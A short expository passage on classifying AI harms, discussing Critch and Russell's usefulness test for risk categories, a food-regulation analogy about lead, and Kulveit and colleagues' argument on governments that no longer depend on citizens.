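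Critch and Russell offer a good test for any classification, which is whether it reveals new risks or suggests helpful ways to intervene. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but fail this test. The category "diffusion of responsibility" does better because it draws attention to harm from many AI systems interacting and suggests that a regulator should examine their combined effects.

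They compare this with the regulation of food. A single meal may contain too little lead to notice, but small amounts can gradually damage people's mental health, and widespread damage could weaken the institutions that depend on those people. Regulators can set limits and test food because they know that lead is the problem. They could do much less if researchers had told them only that the food system was dangerous. An account of structural risk has to be similarly specific to be useful. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, argue that a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them.
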